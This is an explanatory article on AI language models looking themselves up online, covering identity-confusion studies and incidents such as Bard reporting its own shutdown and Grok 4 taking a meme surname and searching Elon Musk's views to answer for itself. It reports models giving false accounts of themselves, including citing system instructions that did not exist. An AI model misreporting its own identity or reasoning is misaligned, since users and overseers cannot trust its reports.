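# When AI models search for information about themselves and find the wrong entity

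## What it means for a model to look itself up

A self-search is a web or tool query that an AI language model issues to answer a question about itself. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What is your surname?" and the chatbot has no surname but can search the web. It may search for its own name, find a page that pairs that name with a surname, and give the surname as its own. The page may be a joke or may be about something else with the same name. xAI reported that its model Grok 4 had picked up a surname from a viral meme, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

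Many people ask a chatbot about its version, developer, price or how much text it can handle. The answers are self-reports, which are statements a model makes about itself, including its abilities and views. A model can produce a self-report without inspecting anything, by continuing a text plausibly, just as it can produce a sentence about the Battle of Hastings. The self-report's reliability depends on where its content came from.

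### Where self-reports come from

A model's information about itself can come from three places. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The system prompt contains instructions and facts that the operator, the company running the chatbot, places before the conversation. Retrieved text is web pages or other documents that software fetches while the model is answering and adds to the model's input.

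How well each of these works depends on how exact an answer the user needs. Model names usually have three levels of exactness. In "Claude Opus 5.5", Claude is the family, the developer's whole line of models. Opus is the tier, a class within the family that differs from the others in power and price. The version, 5.5, identifies the particular release. Other developers order the parts differently, as in GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, where the version comes before the tier.

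A model's weights are a poor source of information about its version. Developers train a model on text from before its release, and that text describes the models that already existed. Microsoft's *Data and Privacy*, a support page for customers who run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but as of that August its training data ended in September 2021, so Microsoft expected it to name GPT-3 as OpenAI's latest model. A model also has no built-in way to check which version is running, so Microsoft regards a correct answer from training alone as a matter of chance. Newer training text also includes the output of earlier chatbots. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on identity in AI systems, gives this as one reason why later models have wrongly claimed to be ChatGPT.

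A model's weights also cannot contain a version number that its developer picks after training ends. But a developer that has already chosen a name can teach it during post-training, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Why Does the Model Claim to Be a Different Model?*, a help page from the chat application vendor Chatbox AI, is therefore too sweeping when it states that developers assign a model's name only after training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), for example, taught its open model Tülu 3 its name during post-training. Using the training data Ai2 published, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that 220 of about 940,000 prompts taught the model who it is. Those prompts also led Tülu 3 to sometimes state that Ai2 had made other developers' models.

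Tests show that a model's weights retain its family more reliably than its exact name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials and their actual model name in none. But models also get the family wrong. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 newer models "What model are you?" ten times each. Of the answers, 8.0% named the exact model, 43.6% gave only the vendor or family, and 25.2% named a model from the wrong vendor.

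An operator can supply the missing facts in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a translated documentation page, contains a prompt that the company's apps place before some conversations with Claude Opus 5. This prompt, dated 9 November 2026, names the version the user selected, lists the other current models and describes events of June 2026, after the model's training data ends. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), another translated page, contains the 24 July prompt for the same model, whose list includes Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 instead of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic could update the list by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model.

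A system prompt helps only in the conversations that contain it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the company's app prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 "what model are you?" through the API in May 2025, the reply gave the family and the developer but not the tier or version. Anthropic also does not publish the prompts for chats with web search turned on, so outsiders cannot check what information its models receive about their own identity in the chats where they can search for themselves.

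### A search in five steps

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input for use in its answer. In a simple arrangement, the operator's software runs a search for every question and inserts the results before the model generates anything. In a chatbot with a search tool, the model's own output triggers the search. According to Yan and colleagues, the model outputs a request to use a tool, a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

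Suppose that someone using Claude Fable 5.2 asks, "What do you cost through the API?" A self-search would then run as follows.

1. The model decides whether to search. In practice this means that it generates either an answer or a request for the search tool. Its training and the system prompt both influence which of the two comes out, and a stale price in the weights does not by itself set off a search.
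2. The model writes a query. A search engine can do nothing with the user's word "you", so the model has to replace it with a name, for example in "Claude Fable 5.2 API price".
3. The search engine returns ranked results, typically a title and a short extract for each page, in order of estimated relevance. The ranking depends on the words of the query. If the query has the wrong name in it, the engine has no means of correcting it.
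4. The model reads the results. The surrounding program places the extracts, or whole pages if the model requests them, in the model's input, next to the system prompt and the user's question.
5. The model answers, or searches again. The answer can draw on the retrieved pages, the system prompt and the weights together, and the user may have no way of telling which of them supplied a given figure.

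A model asked for its own price can easily give another version's. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word-sized piece of text), and the same entry then gives the $10 price of Claude Fable 5.1. A query without the version number can return pages about either release. Even if the model retrieves the right page, it can take the wrong figure from it.

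### From "I" to a name, and from the name to a page

A correct self-search needs two things. First, something has to connect the running model with a name exact enough to search for. Second, the search has to return pages about what the model uses that name to refer to.

When a language model produces the word "I", it can refer to several things. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) defines a model's self-conception by what its "I" refers to and what makes that thing the same over time. Its experiments train models on five alternatives, including the weights, the single running instance and the whole model family. *The Artificial Self* adds the persona and the larger system of model, tools and memory. The choice changes the right answer to everyday questions. "When does your training data end?" concerns the weights, while "Can you open my spreadsheet?" concerns the model and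 any tools the operator has connected to it.

Product names correspond only loosely to these referents. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and Fable has additional safety measures for biology and cybersecurity. Even so, a page about access to Mythos would mislead someone using Fable. A single conversation can also involve more than one model. A user may select Fable 5.2 and receive a reply from Opus 5, because Anthropic's safeguards redirect some queries, and users can switch models mid-conversation. An earlier message in the same chat that reads "I am Claude Sonnet 5.5" may therefore not describe the model now answering, even if it was true of the model that wrote it.

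A model that does not already know which name refers to it cannot find out by searching the web. If models X and Y both retrieve a page headed "Model X: features and prices", they receive the same words, but "I am Model X" is true only for X, and neither model can tell from the page whether it is X. A transcript written in the first person does not help either, because its "I" refers to whatever produced the transcript. The philosopher John Perry called "I" an essential indexical, a word that no description can replace. In his 1979 example, a shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket to find the customer with the torn sack, and stops only when he realises that he is that customer.

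In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sets two conditions for a self-report to count as evidence. The statement must be about the machine that produced it, a condition for which Šekrst cites Perry, and it must depend on the state it reports. The paper concerns claims about consciousness, and its experiments use small models, but both conditions apply equally to claims about version numbers. A model that answers "GPT-4" only because its training text mentions GPT-4 so often would give that answer whatever model it was, so the answer isn't evidence even when it is correct.

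Text that reaches only one model can connect "I" to a name. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, for example, contains the sentence "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." This identifies the model because Anthropic's software puts it in that model's input. Anthropic has also published the sentence on the web, but a model that retrieves it there can't use it to identify itself, because any other model can retrieve it too. Training can also make the connection, but it went wrong with Tülu 3. Murray and colleagues traced the model's mistakes to a pattern triggered by questions about the creator of *an* AI model, so Ai2's training had tied the developer's name to AI models in general as well as to Tülu 3.

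Linking a name to the right documents is a more familiar problem. Entity linking is the task of deciding which real thing a name in a text refers to, for instance whether "Mercury" in a newspaper article is the planet, the metal or the god. An entity-linking program gathers the entities the name might refer to, called candidates, and scores them, usually by how often people use the name for each one and how well the surrounding words fit. It then picks the best candidate or makes a no-match decision, which means that none of them is the thing named. In a self-search, the model has to make the same judgment about every page returned. "Claude" on a page might refer to a person, to Anthropic's family of models, to the chat application or to one particular release.

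The model makes a namesake error when it takes a page about a different thing called Claude to be about itself, and a version error when it takes facts about an earlier or sibling model to be about itself. Version errors are probably harder to notice, because a page about the wrong release has the right developer, the right family and mostly the right vocabulary, and the string "Claude Opus 5" also appears in "Claude Opus 5.5". Even a page about the right model can lead to a false answer. The surname Grok gave for itself came from a meme about the right model, but xAI had not given that model a surname.

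### What depends on the answer

People ask these questions so they can act on the answers. A developer who budgets for Claude Fable 5.2 at the price of 5.1 will overestimate the cost of input by a quarter. Someone who asks "Do you keep my messages?" needs the policy for the product they are using, which may differ from the policy for the same model in another company's application. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, answered a request for details of its API with a link to OpenAI's developer site. The researchers found identity confusion in 7 of the 27 models they tested. In their survey, it reduced respondents' trust in models more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did, although such a survey records reactions to described scenarios, not whether people stop using the product.

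Accountability also suffers when a model can't reliably identify itself. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user selected Claude Opus in the coding tool Antigravity, but the model called itself Sonnet 4.5. The user suspected that the tool was serving a different model or displaying the wrong name. Another participant suggested that Anthropic's own application supplies the name in its system prompt and Antigravity does not. The model's answer could not show which explanation was right. Microsoft tells its customers to check the list of deployments in its management console, which records the model behind each one.

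Agents are models that carry out tasks through tools with little supervision, so there may be no user to notice the mistake. A coding agent told to write a program that calls "the same model as you" has to put a model identifier in the code. Anthropic's identifiers for two neighbouring releases, `claude-opus-5` and `claude-opus-5-5`, are both valid. If the agent writes the wrong one, the program runs without an error message and sends every request to the other model. If a log copies the agent's mistaken statement of its own version, anyone who later uses it to establish which model did the work will get the wrong answer.

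## What models say about themselves without searching

A self-search goes wrong from the first query if the model has the wrong name for itself. If someone asks Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what it costs and it searches for Claude's price, the search engine will return accurate pages about another company's product. The baseline for judging any self-search is therefore how often models get their own names wrong without searching.

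### Asking models for their names

The broadest test of what models say about themselves without searching is a 2026 sweep of 190 models. It tested 180 of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies hosting each model, and ran the other ten directly. Some hosts add a hidden system prompt, which may contain a name. The sweep screened out these hosts by sending a request containing only a word such as "hi". Such a request should come to no more than ten tokens, so a higher count reveals hidden text.

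Each model answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Introduce yourself", with no system prompt. It answered each question five times in each of eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese), for a total of 320 answers per model. GPT-4o mini extracted the name from every answer. Only a wrong family name counted as a mismatch, so a Claude model that gave the wrong version number still passed.

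About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in 320 answers. The median model did so in under 1% of its answers, or three at most, but the rate across all models was about 8% because a minority were wrong very often. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers and used more than a dozen different names. For three versions of Kimi K2, 95–100% of the wrong answers were "Claude".

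English questions produced the fewest wrong names overall and Japanese questions the most. The differences between languages were larger within single models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, so testing only in English would not have revealed them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

The sweep also included the question "Are you X?" in English and Chinese, where X was one of ten real assistants from outside the model's own family. Three invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt, served as controls. A model that says it is Solace will probably say yes to any name, so only agreement above the rate for the invented names indicates a bias towards a particular name. Models agreed most often that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost none agreed that they were Mistral or Llama.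 Users suggest names in the same way when they write "You're ChatGPT, right?", and a model that accepts the suggestion may then search for ChatGPT.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier and smaller sweep, covers 102 models, of which 38 gave another model's name at least once. The share is lower partly because each model gave only 56 answers, in English and Chinese. This sweep also covered the reasoning that some models generate before they answer. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which had the highest rate at 77%, wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond" in its reasoning. A model with a search tool writes its queries at this stage, so the wrong name could easily end up in one. Some of the models were then asked what they would think if someone told them their real name. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had named Google as its developer, corrected itself at once, but Kimi K2.5 said it would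 be sceptical.

In other tests, too, most models named their family correctly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine named the right family every time, and the tenth, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, identified itself as Claude in half of its answers. The researcher Variengien found that models correctly named their family but not their tier or version. Asking again does not always reveal that a name is wrong. In Yan and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini all ten times.

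Models can't work out their identity from their own writing. Bai and colleagues showed each of their ten models a text and asked which of the ten had written it. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. They attributed 97.7% of the texts of about 500 words to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. Yet an outsider can measure differences between models. Yan and colleagues gave 25 models multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as which colour of the rainbow to pick, and could identify the model from ten questions 99.0% of the time.

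These tests overstate how often people using consumer products will get a wrong name. By design, the two sweeps used no system prompt, whereas consumer apps usually have one that states the model's name. The results are a better guide to what software developers get through an API when they supply no name. Some hosts add hidden instructions even to API requests, and the smaller sweep excluded 25 further models, including Grok 4, because every available host did so.

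### Asking indirectly

A model trained to answer "Who are you?" correctly can still give wrong answers to related questions. Li and colleagues found signs of this in 2024. They defined six kinds of identity confusion, in which a model is wrong about its name, its links and documentation, its abilities, its general profile, its affiliations or its creator. They asked each model up to 77 questions and found four of the six kinds. Wrong claims about the creator made up 63.13% of the cases, and wrong profiles and affiliations were also common. Wrong names and links were almost absent, though earlier reports had featured them most. Li and colleagues inferred that developers had fixed these errors because of the publicity. iFlytek's Spark, whose link to OpenAI's developer site had caused an earlier controversy, now passed every question.

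Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested 16 models with indirect questions only. They wrote 12 prompts to elicit the model's name, its developer or the developer's country, hiding the question in something else, such as a story, a puzzle or a picture. One AI model put the prompts to the model under test, and a second decided whether the reply revealed an identity. If it did not, the first model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. They ran each prompt ten times, giving 120 conversations per model, or 90 for models that cannot process images.

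A third AI model then read each conversation and sorted it into one of four groups:

- R: the model gave its right identity.
- D: the model directly claimed a wrong identity, as in "I was made by Y".
- H: the model gave a wrong identity in a hedged or fictional form, as in "If I had to guess, Y".
- N: the model gave no clear identity.

With each letter standing for the number of conversations in its group, the two scores are:

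strict score = D / (R + D + H + N)

lenient score = (D + H) / (R + D + H + N)

Suppose a model has 120 conversations, with 30 in R, 60 in D, 12 in H and 18 in N. Its strict score is 60/120, or 50%, and its lenient score is 72/120, or 60%. A low score is good, but it does not show that the model knows its name, because a model that evaded every question would score 0% on both measures.

Strict scores ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest strict score, and its lenient score was 96%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B scored at or near zero. Scores as high as MiniMax's come from a model under pressure and would be a poor estimate of what happens when a user asks an ordinary question. The scoring also favoured finding errors, since a conversation with both a right claim and a direct wrong claim counted as wrong. No human labelled the full set of conversations. Krishna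 and Jain checked a subset by hand and found that the AI judge separated D from H inconsistently. The lenient score avoids this problem by adding the two together, but it also counts guesses that a model makes inside a story, which are hardly self-reports.

Strict scores fell sharply between neighbouring versions of the same model, from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened their identity training, but did not test this. A rate measured on one version is therefore weak evidence about the next.

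### Why models give the wrong name

One common explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's output. If the training text contains "I am Claude", the new model may learn to say it. *Some models don't identify with their official name* notes that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Distillation would explain why Kimi's wrong answers are nearly always "Claude", but it is a poor explanation for Perceptron Mk1's dozen names. Claude models have also called themselves DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese, and it would be surprising if Anthropic had trained Claude on those models' output. A reader commented on the same post that some models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their later training, called themselves Siri or Alexa. Distillation from Siri is not a plausible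 cause, though the comment gives no figures.

Li and colleagues tried to test for copying directly by comparing how often different models used each part of speech in answers to the same questions. Versions of one model gave similar results, but the confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact. Their comparison is good evidence that the confused models were not other companies' models under a new label. It does not rule out distillation, because a model could learn a rival's name from a small part of its training text and still write differently.

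The chatbot conversations in ordinary web text may also be enough to teach a model the wrong name. The language of the question can affect which name the model gives, since an assistant that writes Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek. This explains Claude's mistakes in Chinese better than distillation does. But web text alone would not make "Are you Qwen?" the most widely accepted suggestion, ahead of ChatGPT, or "Are you Llama?" one of the least accepted. It also would not explain the improvement from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, because the Claude conversations were still on the web when K2.6 was released.

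Choosing a model's name after collecting most of its training text can cause a different kind of mistake. Bai and colleagues found a case in which GPT-5, choosing from a list of possible authors that included itself, reasoned that "gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real". A model in that position has good evidence for its family but none for its version. Late naming can't explain why a model gives the wrong family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question, even though the name Claude was public long before Anthropic trained that model.

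The model may also be right and the label wrong, if a host has secretly substituted a different model. *Forty Questions* (2026) tests for this with one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color". Forty answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. Of 96 services tested, 92 were running the model they advertised. Of the other four, one had substituted a different model, one gave results consistent with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unresolved. That is far too little substitution to explain why 60% of models sometimes give a wrong name.

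A combination of web text and uneven post-training best fits the findings. On this account, a developer teaches the model its name for some languages and phrasings, and elsewhere the model falls back on names that were common in its earlier training text. Opus 4.8 would have learned its name well in English but less well in Chinese, and Qwen2.5 well in Chinese but less well in Korean. A new version could improve quickly if its developer added more examples. Distillation could still determine which name a particular model falls back on. This explanation is an inference, because few developers publish the post-training data that would confirm it. It also leaves at least one result unexplained: Opus 4.8 gave wrong names more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's API.

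### Judging what they know

A model that has its name right must still either answer from its weights or search. It chooses wrongly if it misjudges what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this misjudgement with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar figures. For each fact, a model first tried to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate prompt, it picked both a value and a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340 facts and a chance score of about 27%.

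| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

The second column covers all 2,226 facts and the other two cover the 1,340, so small differences between the columns mean little. The large differences go in opposite directions. GPT-5 got far more facts right than it claimed to know, while Qwen3-8B claimed to know about twice as many as it got right. If the same holds for facts about themselves, a model like GPT-5 would search for things already in its weights, and a model like Qwen3-8B would confidently give an old price without searching. This is an extrapolation, because FinDendro contains no questions about the models.

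GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know. This is compatible with the more optimistic result in Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which found that larger models could estimate quite accurately whether their answers were right, provided that the questions came in a suitable format. But one added instruction could change GPT-5's claims without changing the knowledge they were supposed to describe. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of facts it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely moved, from 76% to 75%.

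Models often report the date on which their training data ends, but even the right answer can be unclear. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the FinDendro facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but it claimed to know such facts until early 2023, and its developer, Meta, gives December 2023 as the cutoff. A self-search that found Meta's date would give the official answer but mislead a user who wanted to know how recent the model's knowledge was. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates these dates by asking models about recent events and finding the point at which their accuracy drops. According to the *LLMLagBench* results page, the dates models give often differ from the measured ones by months or years, and many models have several partial cutoffs.

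*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) looks at what models do instead of what they claim. It tested five commercial models on questions drawn from news of 17–18 November 2025, after they were trained, so the answers were outside their knowledge. With web search turned off, the models declined between 43% and 77% of these questions and answered the rest. They declined at most 0.5% of questions on related themes with widely known answers, so they could evidently tell the two kinds of question apart to some degree. A question about a model's own price or version may be harder for it to classify, because its weights may already contain a predecessor's price or version.

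## How searches about the self have gone wrong

The best-documented failures of self-search began with questions the model could not answer from its weights, such as when its developer would shut it down or what its surname was. Most of the evidence is screenshots that users posted, which show that these failures happened but not how often.

### Bard and a joke about its closure

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. The same day, Juan Buis, a user interface writer, asked it "how long will it take before google bard will be shut down?" Bard replied that Google had already shut it down on 21 March because of a lack of users. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* traces the answer to a comment on the forum Hacker News, which joked that Google, known for closing its own products, would close Bard in a year.

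Buis had used Bard's name, so the model did not have to work out what "you" referred to, and it found a comment about the right product. But the comment was a joke about a future closure. Bard's answer described the closure as having already happened and added a date and a reason, neither of which was in the joke as Windows Central describes it, so retrieval explains only part of the mistake.

Bard also disproved its answer by giving it, because a chatbot that Google had shut down could not have replied. To notice this, Bard would have had to recognize itself as the "Google Bard" in the comment. It referred to Bard in the third person throughout its reply.

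By the next morning, Microsoft's Bing Chat was repeating the claim. When Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, asked it about Bard, it replied that Google had shut Bard down, citing Windows Central's article about Bard's mistake. Sean Endicott, who wrote that article, describes his surprise in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat*. His headline had called Bard's answer an obvious mistake, but Bing's citation did not show the headline.

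Bard's false self-report became a source in five steps:

1. A commenter on Hacker News joked about Bard's closure.
2. Bard retrieved the comment and stated the closure as fact.
3. Buis posted Bard's answer on Twitter.
4. News sites reported the answer as a mistake.
5. Bing retrieved one of these reports and stated the closure as fact.

Buis and the journalists accurately reported what Bard had said, but to do so they had to repeat the false claim, and Bing then repeated it without saying it was a mistake. The claim had also gained authority, since Bard had relied on a forum joke and Bing could cite a technology news site. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) adds that someone had used ChatGPT to write a fake news story about the closure.

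Bing was describing a competitor's product, so its answer was not a self-report. After about a day it declined to comment on whether Google had closed Bard, and later it answered correctly. Endicott found that Bing cited the same article for the correct answer as it had for the wrong one. The article had called Bard's answer a mistake from the start, so a lack of accurate sources cannot explain Bing's error.

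### Grok's surname

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Unlike Grok 3, it had training in the use of tools, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Four days later a user, Riley Goodside, told Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to "return your surname and no other text". It answered "Hitler" in five separate chats in a row. TechIssuesToday found that other users got "Smith", "4" or "none", and that the ordinary Grok 4 also sometimes answered "Hitler".

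Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same question in parallel, and they compare their findings before it answers. This offers little protection against a freak search result if all the agents search the same web and find the same posts.

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, is that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme dated from 8 July, when the @grok account on X, which replies to users who tag it, praised Hitler and adopted that name. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, attributes the posts to Grok 3, which Musk replaced with Grok 4 the next day. The Intercept (2025) also dates the unveiling of Grok 4 to the day after the posts. The meme therefore concerned the right family but the wrong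 version.

"MechaHitler" was not Grok 3's surname either. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed the posts on a software update upstream of the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update brought back some discarded instructions and was live for 16 hours. According to a further statement reproduced in Willison (2025), one of these instructions told the bot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this led the bot to go along with whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. If xAI's account is right, the bot used the phrase "MechaHitler" for part of a day while following faulty instructions.

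The surname case combines a version error with a false-claim error. Grok 4 treated its predecessor's posts as facts about itself and took from them a surname that no version of Grok had. It was not a namesake error, because "Grok" meant xAI's chatbot on all of these pages. One could also see the @grok account as the same Grok whichever model runs it. xAI's description of the meme, in which "it called itself" MechaHitler, fits this view. On that view there was no version error, but the surname was still false.

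The account's own posts did not help establish which model was responsible. On the evening of 8 July it described the earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". According to Czopek's dates, Grok 3 was still running that evening, so the account was apparently blaming an earlier model for the current model's posts.

By 13 July Grok 4's searches were also finding posts about its own answers. TechIssuesToday reproduces a screenshot in which the model's displayed reasoning cites recent X posts about Grok 4 Heavy giving "Hitler" as its surname. The posts were about the right version and accurately reported its answer, but the model mistakenly treated that answer as evidence of a surname. Unlike Bard's false self-report, which had misled a different chatbot, this one misled the model that had produced it. Each new screenshot users posted gave later searches more to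 find.

Search may not be the whole explanation. TechIssuesToday also saw screenshots of an earlier Grok and other companies' models giving the same surname, and it is unclear whether those models had searched. Several users asked Grok how it got the name, but a model's account of its own answer is weak evidence. *The Mirror Test* (2026), a small test by The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI models, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Glimmer 30B cited system instructions to justify their self-reports, even though the requests sent to them contained none.

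### Grok's opinions

Users had already noticed another odd kind of search in Grok 4. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tested the model on 11 July by asking "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and requesting a one-word answer. According to the displayed reasoning, Grok has no personal opinions, and a search might help because the topic was controversial. The model searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. After retrieving ten web pages and 19 posts, it answered "Israel".

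Willison also reproduced another user's screenshot of the same question. In that run, Grok 4 first searched X for posts by the @grok account and found no recent ones on the topic. It then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", retrieved 40 pages and answered "Palestine". The other run, which had searched for Musk's views, gave the opposite answer. Two runs can't show that the searches caused the difference, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Testing that would require repeating the question many times with and without Musk's posts among the results.

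In the second run, Grok 4 searched for the right name, but the results were still weak evidence about itself. The model was only two days old, so almost anything on the web about Grok's past statements would have been about earlier versions.

Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. It identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and included an instruction to find sources representing all sides when a controversial question needed a search. Willison's best guess was that the model combined the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's view when asked for its own. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". The traces confirm the searches and the remark about having no opinions. The aim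 of aligning with the company is xAI's interpretation, which its short statement did not test.

This is a stand-in error, in which the model reports the views or traits of its developer or its developer's owner as its own. Unlike in the Bard and surname cases, the mistake began in the query, where the model had replaced "you" with "Elon Musk". The search engine returned results that matched the query, and Musk's posts may have accurately reflected his views. Grok 4 made this mistake even though its system prompt gave its correct name, version and developer, and Willison's explanation implies that this information helped to cause it.

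Grok 4's behavior depended on the wording and topic of the question. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model ran three web searches and two searches of X, then produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side instead of the one word he had requested. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists searches for Musk's opinions on abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but none when a user asked about the best type of mango. xAI soon changed the system prompt to discourage such searches. It also announced a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the company did not think the prompt alone was responsible.

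TechIssuesToday mentions that Grok had earlier made an even plainer stand-in error by answering questions about Musk in the first person, as if it were Musk. The article does not link this to a search, and a model that associates itself closely with its owner could make the mistake from its weights alone.

### What sets off a search

A chatbot with a search tool does not search for every question, because searching takes time and computing power. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes automated systems that determine when to search based on the prompt and its context. AI companies do not disclose how these systems work.

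The Tow Center's main example is the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces in January 2026. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied that it had not happened. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the answers differed because ChatGPT decided to search the second time. That is the most plausible explanation, but the question was asked only twice, and OpenAI could also have adjusted its search settings after the first failure.

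Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. Users could not tell this from the answer, which suggested that reports of the capture were probably misinformation.

The Grok cases suggest two further triggers for searching when a model is asked about itself. The model may lack information, as in xAI's explanation that Grok 4 searched because it had no surname. Its instructions may also prompt a search, since Grok 4's system prompt told it how to search on controversial topics. In Willison's test, replacing "you" with "one" in the question changed what Grok 4 searched for, but it still searched, so the word "you" was probably not a trigger.

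If models search more readily when they have no answer than when they have an outdated one, they will tend to search for the wrong things. A model that learned an old price in training may not look up the current one. If the same model is asked for its surname, it has no answer to recall, so it searches, and it can find only jokes and guesses because no true answer exists. This is an inference from a few incidents, most of them with one model.

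### When searching changes little

Web access does not always change what a model reports about itself. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models "Which AI model do you think you are?" through OpenRouter, with no system prompt. The models could give several guesses, each with a probability, and the probabilities did not have to add up to one. The models correctly identified only their model family.

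Variengien also asked the models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability into one number. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from its small, cheap tier, gave similar estimates.

Variengien then gave the models free access to the web and let them write and run code to test their own abilities. The models barely changed their views of themselves. When they did, it was mostly because a model worked out when its training data ended and assumed that it must be a model released after that date. Variengien describes the experiment as quick.

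A knowledge cutoff can rule out earlier releases, but it cannot identify a model because every later release remains possible. It also cannot distinguish models with the same training, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Models also often misjudge where their knowledge ends. If Llama-3.3-70B took mid-2021 as its cutoff, the point at which its accuracy fell to chance in tests by Qian and colleagues, it could not rule out any Llama release, because Meta released the first Llama in 2023.

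Variengien suggests that models form their view of themselves mainly from training text about earlier models. They solve millions of difficult tasks during training but seem to retain no memory of having been able to. That would explain why even a very capable model describes itself as if it were an older one.

Whether the models were wrong to change so little depends on the question. A model cannot learn its own version from a web page, so it should not adopt one it finds there. But a model that writes a program and runs it successfully has direct evidence of its ability, so it is a mistake not to raise a low estimate.

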